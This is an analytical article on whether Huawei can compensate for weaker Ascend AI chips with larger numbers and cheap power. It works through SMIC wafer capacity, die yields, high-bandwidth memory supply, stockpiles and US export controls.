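# Can China make up for weaker AI chips with more of them and cheap power?

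## The claim that many weaker chips can match fewer strong ones

Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the large amounts of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia dominates the world market, and its chips are faster and more energy-efficient than Huawei's. US export controls restrict what Nvidia may sell to China and keep Huawei from using the foreign factories that could make better Ascend chips. Huawei says China can compensate by linking a larger number of weaker chips and running them on plentiful power.

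The best-known version of this claim comes from Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, in an interview on the front page of People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, on 10 June 2025. *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research* (Schneider, 2025) provides an annotated translation. Ren conceded that Huawei's single chips are a generation behind America's, but said the company could "use mathematics to compensate for physics" and clusters to compensate for single chips. He also spoke of "non-Moore's" making up for "Moore's", meaning that Huawei would look for gains outside Moore's law, the old trend by which chips become about twice as good for the same money every two years. Later in the interview, he said that AI needs ample power and good networks, and counted both among China's advantages.

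It is unclear how much Ren was claiming. In one answer he promised only "practical applications" and enough computing for current needs, but in another he made the much stronger claim that stacking and clustering bring results level with the state of the art. Schneider notes this mismatch, and also that Huawei and the Chinese government gain from looking weak, since Washington might then relax, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gains from making Huawei look strong, since he wants permission to sell in China. Because of these incentives, both Ren's modest statements and Huang's warnings about Huawei are weak evidence.

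In September 2025, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, told reporters, "You use five chips? I can use ten," while admitting to a lag of one or two generations (Sun, 2025, *Huawei's Ultimate Weapon is not AI Chips, Says Huawei's Rotating Chair*). He explained in a keynote that month that mainland China will trail in chip manufacturing for a relatively long time, so Huawei has to get its computing power by combining the chips it can make (Xu, 2025, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*). A year later, another rotating chairman, David Wang, said that Huawei's largest linked systems could support up to a million AI processors (AsiaOne, 2026, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*).

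The research institute Epoch AI doubts that using more chips will close the gap by 2030, because Huawei makes fewer chips than Nvidia and each is weaker. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a Beijing chip investor who said the real bottleneck is getting the chips to work together in a cluster.

Xu's ten-for-five offer is to a single customer. Huawei may well be able to honour it for one buyer, or for twenty, and still be unable to manufacture enough extra chips to honour it for a whole country.

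### The parts of an AI chip

"Chip" can mean either a bare piece of silicon or the finished device, so counts of Ascend chips can differ by a factor of two. The finished device is a package that holds one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with memory beside them. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, has two logic dies, as does its successor, the 950. The memory stores the model's numbers and feeds them to the logic dies.

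The best memory for this job is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Manufacturers make it by stacking ordinary memory dies, which fits a lot of capacity into a small area. Thousands of very fine wires connect the stack to the logic die, usually through an interposer, a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring that lies underneath both. A circuit board can't carry nearly as many connections, so conventional memory mounted on one delivers data far more slowly. Advanced packaging joins the logic, memory and interposer without damaging them. It also lets designers put several logic dies in one package when they want more computing power, because a single die can't be much larger than 850 square millimetres.

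A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing. Newer nodes, such as "7 nm" or "3 nm", fit more transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing) into the same area. According to Epoch AI's figures, the node Nvidia uses for its newest chips is about twice as dense as the best one in mass production in China. The most advanced nodes rely on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and export controls have kept all of these machines out of China. Chinese factories instead print fine patterns in several passes with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which takes longer, costs more and leaves more room for error.

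Yield is the share of dies, or of finished packages, that work. Defects fall roughly at random across a wafer, the silicon disc from which a factory cuts its dies, so a larger die is more likely to contain one, and the share of dies without defects falls exponentially with area. Epoch AI calculates that a process yielding 70% on a 137-square-millimetre phone processor would yield 12% on an 800-square-millimetre AI die. This is probably why Huawei shrank its logic dies from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the 950.

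By CSIS's early-2025 figures, a wafer of the older, larger dies produced about six finished chips. About 80 dies fit on a wafer. At a yield of 20%, 16 of them worked fully, enough for eight two-die packages, and about three in four packages survived assembly.

The companies that matter divide the work like this:

| Stage | Huawei's Ascend chips | Nvidia's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Huawei | Nvidia |
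| Logic dies | SMIC, China's leading foundry (a factory that makes chips to others' designs); earlier also TSMC | TSMC, of Taiwan |
| HBM | Earlier Samsung and SK hynix; now also CXMT and the smaller XMC, both Chinese | SK hynix and Samsung, of South Korea; Micron, of the United States |
| Programming software | CANN | CUDA |

The word "earlier" in the Huawei column matters because the number of Ascends that Huawei sold in 2025 is a poor guide to what Chinese factories can make alone. A teardown of the 910C, cited by Epoch AI, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from the Korean makers. China is weaker in memory than in logic. No Chinese maker had HBM in volume by late November 2026, according to Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*. Huawei plans to disclose an HBM design with twice the data-pin density of the chips that Samsung and SK hynix now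 mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026), but disclosing a design does not mean Huawei can supply the memory.

### The export controls

Except where another source appears, the dates and details below come from CSIS.

- 2019 and 2020: Washington barred Huawei from acquiring advanced components in 2019, as Lim (2025), in *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls*, recounts. A tighter listing in 2020 cut its Ascend and phone processors off from TSMC.
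- October 2022: The United States restricted sales to China of AI chips that exceeded set levels of processing power and of interconnect speed (how fast chips pass data to each other), along with advanced chipmaking tools. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower interconnects and stayed legal.
- 2023: The Netherlands restricted exports of DUV machines in the middle of the year, after SMIC had already stocked up. In October the United States changed its thresholds to catch the A800 and H800.
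- December 2024: The United States restricted sales of advanced HBM to the whole of China. The plan had leaked in August, which gave Chinese buyers months to stockpile.
- January 2025: The "Foundry Rule" limited advanced chip production at companies such as TSMC to approved customers. Officials told CSIS that Huawei had by then obtained more than two million Ascend logic dies from TSMC through shell companies.

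Chinese companies were able to stockpile supplies before several of these export rules took effect, because the rules came late or with enough warning. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to run out by the end of 2026, so this year is a poor basis for projecting a trend.

### The calculation

Whether quantity can make up for quality comes down to a product of three terms:

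useful computing power = number of chips × rated speed per chip × utilisation

Rated speed is the number of arithmetic operations per second listed on the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is the share of that speed that a real job achieves. Chips are idle part of the time while they wait for data from memory or from one another, and the idle share tends to grow as systems get larger.

The number of chips needs a calculation of its own, since a package with logic and no memory is useless, and so is the reverse. For a chip with two logic dies:

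number of chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (working logic dies ÷ 2) and (memory available ÷ memory per chip)

Huawei's stockpile of foreign parts shows how the scarcest component limits chip production. Its two million TSMC dies are enough for one million 910Cs. Each 910C also needs 128 gigabytes of HBM, or eight 16-gigabyte stacks. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms stockpiled roughly 13 million of these stacks before the December 2024 rule and assumes that 80% went to Huawei. That would give Huawei 10.4 million stacks, enough for 1.3 million chips. Logic dies were therefore the limit, and more memory would not have increased output. If three-quarters of the packages survived assembly, the stockpile could yield about 750,000 finished chips.

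The shortage has since shifted. Epoch AI now regards HBM as the binding constraint on Huawei's production. If so, extra wafers from SMIC do little for any chip that needs HBM, and forecasts that only multiply SMIC's capacity by the number of dies per wafer can be badly wrong. Huawei can partly avoid this constraint by designing chips around LPDDR, the cheaper, slower memory used in phones, and it appears to have done so with one version of the Ascend 950.

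Total computing power depends on the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each, so shortfalls in both compound. A company with a quarter as many chips, each a quarter as fast, has a sixteenth of the computing power, before accounting for utilisation. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, a figure that results from this kind of compounding.

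Electricity limits how many chips a data centre can run and adds a running cost, which is higher for chips that use more energy per operation. It isn't one of the factors multiplied to give total computing power. Abundant cheap power raises the limit and lowers the bill, but it can't supply the logic dies and memory stacks needed to make more chips. It therefore increases computing power only where finished chips would otherwise sit unused for lack of electricity, or where the bill would have deterred a buyer. Ren's remarks about China's grid and about clusters are separate arguments, and the first could be entirely true without making the second true.

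### The H100-equivalent

Adding up different chips requires a common unit, usually the Nvidia H100, which began shipping in 2022. Chip speed is measured in PFLOPS, or millions of billions of operations per second, and depends on the number format. FP16, FP8 and FP4 store each number in 16, 8 and 4 bits respectively, and using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less precise. Epoch AI divides a chip's FP8 speed by the H100's, which is 1.979 PFLOPS. The 910C has no native FP8, so Epoch AI divides its FP16 speed by the H100's FP16 speed of 0.989 PFLOPS.

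Huawei rates the Ascend 950 at 1 PFLOPS in FP8, about half as much as an H100, so 100,000 of them are equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. Xu's ratio of ten weaker chips to five stronger ones is therefore almost exactly right for the Ascend 950 and the H100. Matching one of the chips that Nvidia sells now would take far more than two Ascend 950s.

It is easy to mistakenly compare chips' speeds in different number formats. The Ascend 950 reaches 2 PFLOPS in FP4, and comparing that with the H100's FP8 figure makes the two chips look equal.

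The unit measures only how fast chips do arithmetic, so it leaves out memory and networking. Huawei sells the 950 in two versions with the same logic dies, and each counts as half an H100, although one moves data from memory at 1.6 terabytes per second and the other at 4. That difference matters little for prefill, when a language model processes the prompt, but a great deal for decode, when it generates the answer. Similarly, 10,000 chips in one well-connected system count the same as 10,000 scattered across small data centres.

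The third omission is software. Suppose, for illustration, that five H100s run a job at 40% utilisation and ten Ascend 950s run it at 30% because their software is less mature. The H100s would deliver about 4 PFLOPS of useful FP8 arithmetic and the Ascends about 3, so it would take 13 or 14 Ascends to match the five H100s.

These omissions bias the comparison in both directions. Epoch AI thinks that counting H100-equivalents overstates Huawei's real performance because CANN is immature. But Huawei's output compares better with Nvidia's when Epoch AI measures memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic.

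### A year's output and the installed stock

Production is the number of chips a company makes in a year. The installed stock is the number of chips now running, whatever year they were made. Announcements often give the installed stock in a way that sounds like annual production.

Huawei's deployment figures for its SuperPoDs, which are large linked systems, are running totals. Xu said in September 2025 that the company had deployed more than 300 of the model that joins up to 384 Ascend 910Cs. A year later the total for 910C systems was more than 1,000, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If every system were full, that would be about 384,000 chips in place, of which about 270,000 were added during the year. Treating the running total as annual output would overstate the year's figure by more than 40%.

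China's installed stock also includes chips that Huawei did not make. Some are A800s and H800s that Nvidia sold legally before October 2023. Others are H20s, a weaker chip for the Chinese market of which Nvidia reportedly shipped a million in 2024. The stock also includes smuggled chips and chips from other Chinese designers such as Cambricon. A Chinese laboratory can train a model on any of these, so a strong Chinese model does not prove that Huawei's production is large. Production is the better guide to whether Huawei can supply the extra chips that its argument needs. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company admitted in September 2026 that supply cannot keep up.

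## How many logic dies SMIC can make

The number of working logic dies SMIC can make is the number of wafers it processes, multiplied by the dies that fit on each wafer and by the yield, the share of dies that work. The number of dies per wafer can be calculated from the dimensions of the die and the wafer. SMIC does not publish wafer output or yield for its advanced processes, so outsiders estimate them from teardowns, equipment purchases and conversations with people in the industry. Their estimates of wafer output alone differ by more than a factor of two.

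### Printing fine patterns without EUV

A lithography scanner shines light through a mask to print a circuit pattern on a wafer. The wavelength of the light limits how close together the printed lines can be. DUV scanners use a wavelength of 193 nanometres, against 13.5 for EUV, and in a single exposure they can print lines that repeat about every 80 nanometres. Engineers call this repeat distance the pitch. The densest layers of a 7 nm-class die need a pitch of about 40 nanometres or less. (Despite the name, nothing on the die has to measure 7 nanometres.)

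SMIC reaches a finer pitch by multiplying the lines after printing them. In double patterning, the factory prints temporary lines, coats them with a thin film, and etches the film away except on the sides of each line. It then removes the temporary lines, leaving two thin walls in place of each one, which halves the pitch. Quadruple patterning repeats the procedure on the walls and halves the pitch again.

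Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, show where SMIC needs each method. They and their colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis cut up a Kirin 9030, Huawei's newest phone processor, and measured its layers under an electron microscope. The fins, the thin ridges of silicon that form the transistors, repeat about every 32 nanometres, which fits quadruple patterning from a printed pitch of 128 nanometres. The lowest wiring layer, with a pitch of 32.5 nanometres, also shows signs of quadruple patterning. The next two layers, at 38 and 40 nanometres, need only double patterning, and wires from the fifth layer up are coarse enough for a single exposure. Ahmad and Wagner saw no wiring that needed quadruple patterning on TSMC's N6, a process of similar density that uses EUV.

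Every extra round of patterning adds coating, etching and cleaning steps, and some rounds add masks. Each mask has to line up with the patterns already on the wafer to within a few nanometres, and misalignment can break a wire or join two that should be separate. The extra steps also reduce the number of wafers the same machines can make each month. *华为43%，寒武11%*, a column on the Chinese business site TMTPost, puts SMIC's time per wafer at two to three times TSMC's and its cost at 40–50% more, but gives no source for either figure.

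Slow processing also delays the benefit of new capacity. For example, if it took eight months to turn a wafer into finished chips, a wafer started in May 2026 would not produce finished chips until January 2027.

### SMIC's N+2 and N+3 processes

SMIC calls its successive 7 nm-class processes N+1, N+2 and N+3. Huawei returned to high-end phones in 2023 with the Kirin 9000S, which was made on N+2. N+3 first appeared in the Kirin 9030 in late 2025, and TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process from a separate teardown.

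Between N+2 and N+3, SMIC cut the height of the basic circuit cell and the spacing between transistor gates by 9.5% each, so the same cell takes about 18% less area. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that N+3 fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6. Much of the gain comes from layout tricks, such as using only two fins per transistor and placing the gate's electrical contact directly over the transistor's working part. SMIC has few such tricks left, since several layers of N+3 are already close to the practical limit of DUV.

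TechInsights found that N+3, which news reports often call a "5 nm" process, is substantially less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. It is also less power-efficient than its density would suggest. In Ahmad and Wagner's comparison, Apple's low-power phone core does 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core on less than a quarter of the power, although Apple's better core design explains some of that difference.

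These measurements all come from phone processors. Epoch AI and Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* both say the Ascend 950 also uses N+3. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argues that N+3 is not viable for data center AI chips, because their dies are much larger than a phone processor's and a new process that relies on DUV will have low yields at that size. Huawei has evidently gone ahead anyway, since Epoch AI says the first version of the 950 has been in mass production since early 2026. TechInsights could still be right that making these chips on N+3 is uneconomical, depending on the yield.

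Even the process used to make the older Ascend chips is uncertain. Tom's Hardware reports that the 910B's die was made on N+1, but TrendForce reports that the 910C, which contains two dies of the same design, was made on N+2.

### From a wafer to working dies

Advanced factories use wafers 300 millimetres across. For a die of area A, in square millimetres, a standard approximation is:

dies per wafer ≈ (π × 150² ÷ A) − (π × 300 ÷ √(2A))

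The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's area. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For the 910C's 665-square-millimetre die, the result is 106 − 26, or about 80.

If a single defect is enough to kill a die, the exponential fall in yield with area is:

yield = exp(−defect density × A)

Epoch AI's phone processor, with its 70% yield, supplies a defect density: 0.70 = exp(−D × 1.37), with the area now in square centimetres, so D comes to 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The same density applied to larger dies gives these results:

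| Die | Area (mm²) | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | 137 | 459 | 70% | 321 |
| Ascend 950 logic die | 400 | 143 | 35% | 50 |
| Ascend 910C logic die | 665 | 80 | 18% | 14 |
| An 800 mm² AI die | 800 | 65 | 12% | 8 |

Each Ascend chip needs two dies, so before packaging losses a wafer provides enough for 25 Ascend 950s but only seven 910Cs. Because the 950's die is smaller, 1.8 times as many fit on a wafer and each is twice as likely to work. Each 950 contains less silicon than a 910C, but a wafer of 950 dies still has about 2.1 times as much working silicon as a wafer of 910C dies. The denser N+3 process also makes up for some of the lost area, since a 400-square-millimetre die on N+3 holds roughly as much circuitry as a 490-square-millimetre die on N+2.

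Huawei could also build each chip from four or six even smaller dies. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* describes small dies joined by advanced packaging as China's route to reasonable yields. But assembly would then be riskier, because each additional part is another chance to ruin a package that already contains expensive components.

The 70% yield for the phone processor in this example is an assumption, and the results for large dies are very sensitive to it. If the phone processor yielded 60%, the 910C die would yield 8% and the 950 die 23%. If it yielded 80%, they would yield 34% and 52%. The 910C's yield would therefore roughly quadruple, while the 950's would slightly more than double.

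The formula can also be too pessimistic. Real defects tend to cluster, so several land on the same die and leave its neighbours intact, and a manufacturer can switch off a faulty core and sell the die in a lower grade. But misaligned masks can spoil large parts of a wafer at once, which makes the formula too optimistic for a process with this much multi-patterning, where misalignment is a particular risk.

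### Published yields

Neither Huawei nor SMIC has given an official yield for an Ascend die. The available figures come from unnamed sources and investment banks, and technology sites have repeated them with varying care. Wccftech and TrendForce relay a February 2025 Financial Times report. Saleem's *Mizuho* reports an estimate from Mizuho, and Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* reports one from Morgan Stanley.

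| Date the figure applies to | Yield | Origin | Die or package? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 20% | Financial Times, via Wccftech | Unclear; share of "functional chips" |
| Early 2025 | 20% and 75% | CSIS | Die and package respectively |
| February 2025 | Nearly 40%, with a target of 60% | Financial Times, via Wccftech and TrendForce | Unclear; share of "functional chips" |
| 2025 | About 30% | Mizuho, via Saleem | Probably die, since it describes SMIC's yield |
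| End of 2025 (forecast) | 30% | Morgan Stanley, via Wccftech | Die |
| 2025 | Just over 50% | TMTPost, unsourced | Probably die, for N+2 generally |

The Financial Times figures suggest that yield doubled within a year, but CSIS still put die yield at 20% at the end of that year, and the two banks later gave figures below 40%. The sources may have been measuring different things. If 40% of dies work and 75% of packages survive assembly, then 30% of all dies end up in a finished chip, so 30% and 40% could both be correct for the same production line. Some 910Cs also contained dies from TSMC, so a yield for finished chips would partly reflect TSMC's manufacturing.

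Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* doubted the 20% figure for the 910B, arguing that nobody could afford to make processors at such a yield. This objection is weak because Huawei has lost its other legal supplier and has the state's backing. The article makes a stronger point when it warns that the reporter may have misunderstood what the source was measuring.

On a 665-square-millimetre die, yields of 20%, 30% and 40% mean 16, 24 and 32 working dies per wafer. At the defect densities those yields imply, a 400-square-millimetre die would have yields of 38%, 48% and 58%, or about 54, 69 and 82 working dies per wafer. Estimates for the smaller die are also less uncertain, since the published figures leave a twofold range for the 910C but only about a one-and-a-half-fold range for the 950.

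Those conversions assume that N+3 has as few defects as N+2, but it may well have more. Tom's Hardware quotes a TechInsights analyst who expects "significant yield challenges" from N+3's very fine wiring. The only yield figure for a SMIC "5 nm" process is a rumour of 60–70% on the Chinese social network Weibo, which Wccftech reports was met with disbelief. If the rumour is true and refers to a phone processor of about 137 square millimetres, the 950's die would yield between 23% and 35%. No better-sourced yield for the 950 had appeared by late 2026.

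### The dies from TSMC

Ascend shipments in 2024 and 2025 can't be used to check SMIC's output, because Huawei was also using dies it had obtained from TSMC. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC in 2024 through a shell company, Sophgo. Foundries make chips to their customers' designs, so Sophgo could order Ascend dies as if the design were its own. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo in October 2024, after a die TSMC had made was found in an Ascend processor.

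*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), also published by SemiAnalysis, estimates the total obtained at more than 2.9 million dies, which can be used in either the single-die 910B or the two-die 910C. 3DTested reports that the analyst Lennart Heim also estimates about three million. The officials who spoke to CSIS said "more than two million", which is consistent with both estimates.

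The $500 million price is roughly consistent with 2.9 million working dies. If we assume a 7 nm wafer cost a round $10,000, that money would have bought 50,000 wafers, with room for 4 million dies. A little over 70% of the dies would have had to work, which is believable for a mature TSMC process. At the 18% yield worked out above, SMIC would have needed about 200,000 wafers to make the same number of working dies, or 17,000 a month for a year.

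Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascends shipped in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. If all the 2024 units had one die, the two years' shipments contained about 2 million dies. If a fifth of packages were lost in assembly, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei would have needed about 2.5 million. It could therefore have made every Ascend it shipped in those two years with dies from TSMC.

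Accounts of how many AI dies SMIC has made for Huawei differ widely. 3DTested says that SMIC apparently made none until fairly recently. Patel and colleagues expected it to make some 2.5 million in 2025, enough for a million 910Cs and nearly half a million 910Bs, though many of the dies would go unused until memory was available. Morgan Stanley's estimate of 7,000 wafers a month for Ascend in 2025 comes to about 2 million dies for the year, at 24 working dies per wafer. These two estimates are similar, which gives some support to the higher account, although analysts in this field read one another's work and may share sources.

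In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's stock of TSMC dies to run out within nine months. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei uses up the last of them during 2026. The number of new Ascends will start to reflect how many dies SMIC can make only after that, and even then a backlog of unused SMIC dies could make SMIC's production look higher than it is for the first few quarters.

### How many wafers SMIC can start

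Patel and colleagues estimate SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below as 45,000 wafer starts a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and call these figures conservative. Nikkei Asia's sources said in February 2026 that China as a whole was producing far less, fewer than 20,000 such wafers a month, and aimed for 100,000 within one to two years. One source mentioned a further target of an additional 500,000 by 2030.

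The estimates may differ partly because some measure capacity and others measure output. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* quotes SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, explaining that the company had bought some key equipment early but could not yet get the machines that go with it, so some of that equipment might not form production lines in 2026. An estimate based on scanner purchases would include this equipment, so it could be higher than one based on wafers produced. The article also cites the bank UBS, which put China's 2025 capacity at 30,000–50,000 wafers a month for all processes at 28 nm and below. That total includes older processes, so 7 nm-class capacity must be smaller, which favours Nikkei Asia's number for that year.

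The only more recent figure comes from a July 2026 TMTPost column, which gives a target of 70,000 N+2 wafers a month by the end of the year. This figure deserves little weight because the column also lists Huawei's share as 15,000 of those wafers, or 43%, when 15,000 is 21% of 70,000.

SMIC can still add capacity because the export controls on DUV equipment are incomplete. Patel and colleagues note that a Dutch scanner, ASML's NXT:1980, is good enough for 7 nm-class work if the chipmaker accepts poor throughput and yield, and that the 2025 rules allowed it into China, including some SMIC plants. Japan and the Netherlands have also tended to follow new American restrictions months late.

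Even the low capacity estimate goes a long way with a small die. The table below shows how many Ascend 950s SMIC's dies would allow in a year, if packaging loses one chip in five:

| Wafers a month given to the 950 | 25% die yield | 35% die yield | 50% die yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.9 million | 1.2 million | 1.7 million |
| 10,000 | 1.7 million | 2.4 million | 3.4 million |
| 20,000 | 3.4 million | 4.8 million | 6.9 million |

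So a million 950s a year would need roughly 4,200 wafers a month at a 35% yield, whereas a million 910Cs at an 18% yield would need about 15,000. Shrinking the die did more for Huawei's logic supply than doubling SMIC's capacity would have. Logic supply sets only an upper limit on chip output, and memory supply sets a lower one.

Patel and colleagues write that at most 20,000 wafers a month would produce "millions of Ascend die per month", but they presumably meant per year. By the same arithmetic, 20,000 wafers have room for only 1.6 million of the older dies, including defective ones.

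### Competition for the wafers

Huawei's phone processors are made with the same processes as its AI chips. One wafer can supply about 320 phone processors, seven 910Cs or 25 950s. According to Patel and colleagues, this is why SMIC gave only a small part of its advanced capacity to Ascend chips. Making processors for 10 million phones a year takes about 2,600 wafers a month at a 70% yield, and Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year. Patel and colleagues argue that Huawei could make fewer phones without causing a shortage in China, because Chinese rivals such as Xiaomi and Oppo still get their processors from TSMC. They also believe that Huawei still gets its networking and server processors from TSMC through intermediaries, so SMIC doesn't have to make them.

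But making phone chips also helps SMIC improve its yield. Phone dies are small, so enough of them work to be worth selling even while a process still causes many defects, and the large volumes give engineers plenty of failures to study. Moving all the wafers to Ascend would produce more AI chips right away but would probably slow the yield improvements that later chips depend on.

Huawei shares SMIC's capacity with other Chinese chip designers. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider that limited capacity a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than the ability to design them. Many of the other designers used to have their chips made by TSMC or Samsung and now have no alternative to SMIC. Nikkei Asia reports that central and local governments help decide how much capacity each company gets. Huawei has priority, followed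 by Cambricon, Alibaba's chip arm T-Head, the server maker Sugon and smaller firms such as Moore Threads and MetaX. China's total computing power depends less on which company gets a wafer than on whether the resulting dies are good.

SMIC may not remain the only supplier. According to The Standard's *News of SMICs bid to double 7 nm chip production*, the Financial Times reported in 2025 that a plant dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would start production by the end of that year and two more in 2026, and that together they could exceed SMIC's output from similar lines. Huawei told the Financial Times that it had no plans for its own plants, and it was unclear who owned the three. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei owns and runs such factories, and point to its $7.3 billion of spending on chipmaking equipment in 2024, enough to make it the world's fourth-largest buyer. By February 2026,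 Nikkei Asia was describing one Huawei-linked company, Dongguan Guangmao, as aiming for processes below 10 nm, and another, PengXinWei, as a base for development and test production, which is far smaller in scale than making tens of thousands of wafers a month.

Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, seems to be further along. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* cites a Reuters report that Hua Hong has begun 7 nm production and should reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Ahmad and Wagner say that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong because the government instructed it to. Several thousand wafers a month is very little compared with the 1.3 million that TSMC processes across all its generations, but at a 35% yield, 3,000 a month would provide enough dies for about 700,000 Ascend 950s a year. As a newcomer, Hua Hong probably can't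 match that yield at first.

None of these plants has relieved the shortage so far. SMIC used 93.7% of its total capacity, including old processes, in the second quarter of 2026 (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). In November, Zhao said the industry expects a severe capacity crunch in 2027, lasting until the middle or second half of 2028 (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*).

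## How much high-bandwidth memory Huawei can get

In 2026 Huawei has four sources of memory to go with its logic dies: a stockpile of foreign HBM from 2024, smuggled HBM, a small amount of Chinese HBM, and slower memory that Chinese factories make in bulk. Epoch AI matches each source to the Ascend that can use it and gives these median estimates for the year:

| Source of memory | Chip that uses it | Chips in 2026 |
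|---|---|---|
| Foreign stockpile | 910C | 430,000 |
| HBM from CXMT and XMC | 950DT | 240,000 |
| Smuggled HBM | 950DT | 80,000 |
| Slower Chinese memory, probably LPDDR | 950PR | 750,000 |

The 950PR and 950DT are the two versions of the Ascend 950. By these estimates, half of the year's Ascend chips have no true HBM, and about one in six has HBM made in China.

### How manufacturers build a stack

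HBM starts as wafers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The manufacturer etches deep, narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with copper to make vertical wires called through-silicon vias (TSVs). It glues each wafer to a stiff carrier, grinds the wafer down to about 50 micrometres, and cuts it into dies. Then it stacks eight or twelve of these dies on a base die, joining each layer to the next with tiny solder bumps. The base die connects the stack to the processor.

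Manufacturers test the memory dies before stacking them so that a bad die does not ruin good ones. But grinding can crack a die after it has passed, and a single failed joint can spoil the stack. If each layer were added successfully 95% of the time, 66% of eight-layer stacks and 54% of twelve-layer stacks would come out intact. At 90% per layer, the figures would be 43% and 28%. A stack with sound joints can still be too slow. According to SemiAnalysis, signals take slightly different times to reach each die and the differences grow with the stack's height, so Samsung's newest stacks measure and correct the delays each time they power up. A bad stack that passes testing is especially costly because it can waste a whole package, including the logic dies.

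According to Epoch AI, US export controls restrict the machines that fill TSVs with copper, but only some of the machines that etch them, and place few limits on grinding machines. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, could still buy leading TSV equipment from Japan. The rules kept CXMT from buying the best Korean machines for bonding the layers, but it could run older ones more slowly at little extra cost. The controls therefore seem more likely to delay Chinese HBM than to prevent it.

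### Why language models need fast memory

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights (its stored numbers) from memory. A single 950DT reads 4 terabytes per second, so for a model with 80 gigabytes of weights in FP8, it needs 20 milliseconds per read and can write at most 50 tokens a second when serving one user. A 950PR reads 1.6 terabytes per second and can write at most 20. At its rated speed, either chip would need only about 0.16 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token, so its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

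Operators reduce the waste by answering many users at once, since one reading of the weights can serve all of them. But the chip also keeps a record of each user's conversation, called the KV cache, and has to read each cache separately. Long conversations produce large caches, which use up both memory capacity and bandwidth.

Faster memory would hardly help with prefill, because the chip can process all the tokens of a prompt together. For the same model and a prompt of 2,000 tokens, the arithmetic takes about 0.32 seconds at the rated speed, while even the 950PR can read the weights in 0.05 seconds.

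### The stockpile from 2024

Most of the HBM in Huawei's chips so far has come from Samsung. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung directly supplied 11.4 million of the 13 million stacks that reached China before the export rule of December 2024 took effect. It shipped 7 million of them between 2 December, when the US announced the rule, and the 31 December deadline for full compliance. Samsung had failed to win a place in the main Western AI chips and had memory to sell. The 13 million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, before any losses in assembly.

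How much memory Huawei had left for 2026 depends on its share of the stockpile and how much it had already used. Epoch AI assumes Huawei's share was 80%, or 10.4 million stacks, and subtracts the memory used in about 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs. If a fifth of packages fail, those chips used 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million would make 280,000 finished 910Cs. Epoch AI raises this to 430,000 because it assumes that some of the 2025 chips used smuggled memory, which left more of the stockpile for 2026.

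The remainder of 280,000 is a small difference between two large and uncertain numbers. It would fall to 150,000 if Huawei got 70% of the stacks instead of 80%, and rise to 410,000 if it got 90%. Patel and colleagues expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025, and a modest change in Epoch AI's inputs would bring its estimate close to that result.

The remaining memory is also of limited use. The 16-gigabyte stacks are mostly HBM2E, an older generation. Huawei can use them to make more 910Cs, but not its newest chip, the 950DT, which has room for only four stacks and needs each to hold at least 24 gigabytes and run faster than HBM2E can.

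### Smuggled memory

Patel and colleagues allege that CoAsia Electronics and Faraday sent HBM to China attached to chips that did not work, presumably so that the buyers could remove the memory. They say the two companies' revenues had returned to normal by September 2025, and they believed this trade had stopped, though others might continue.

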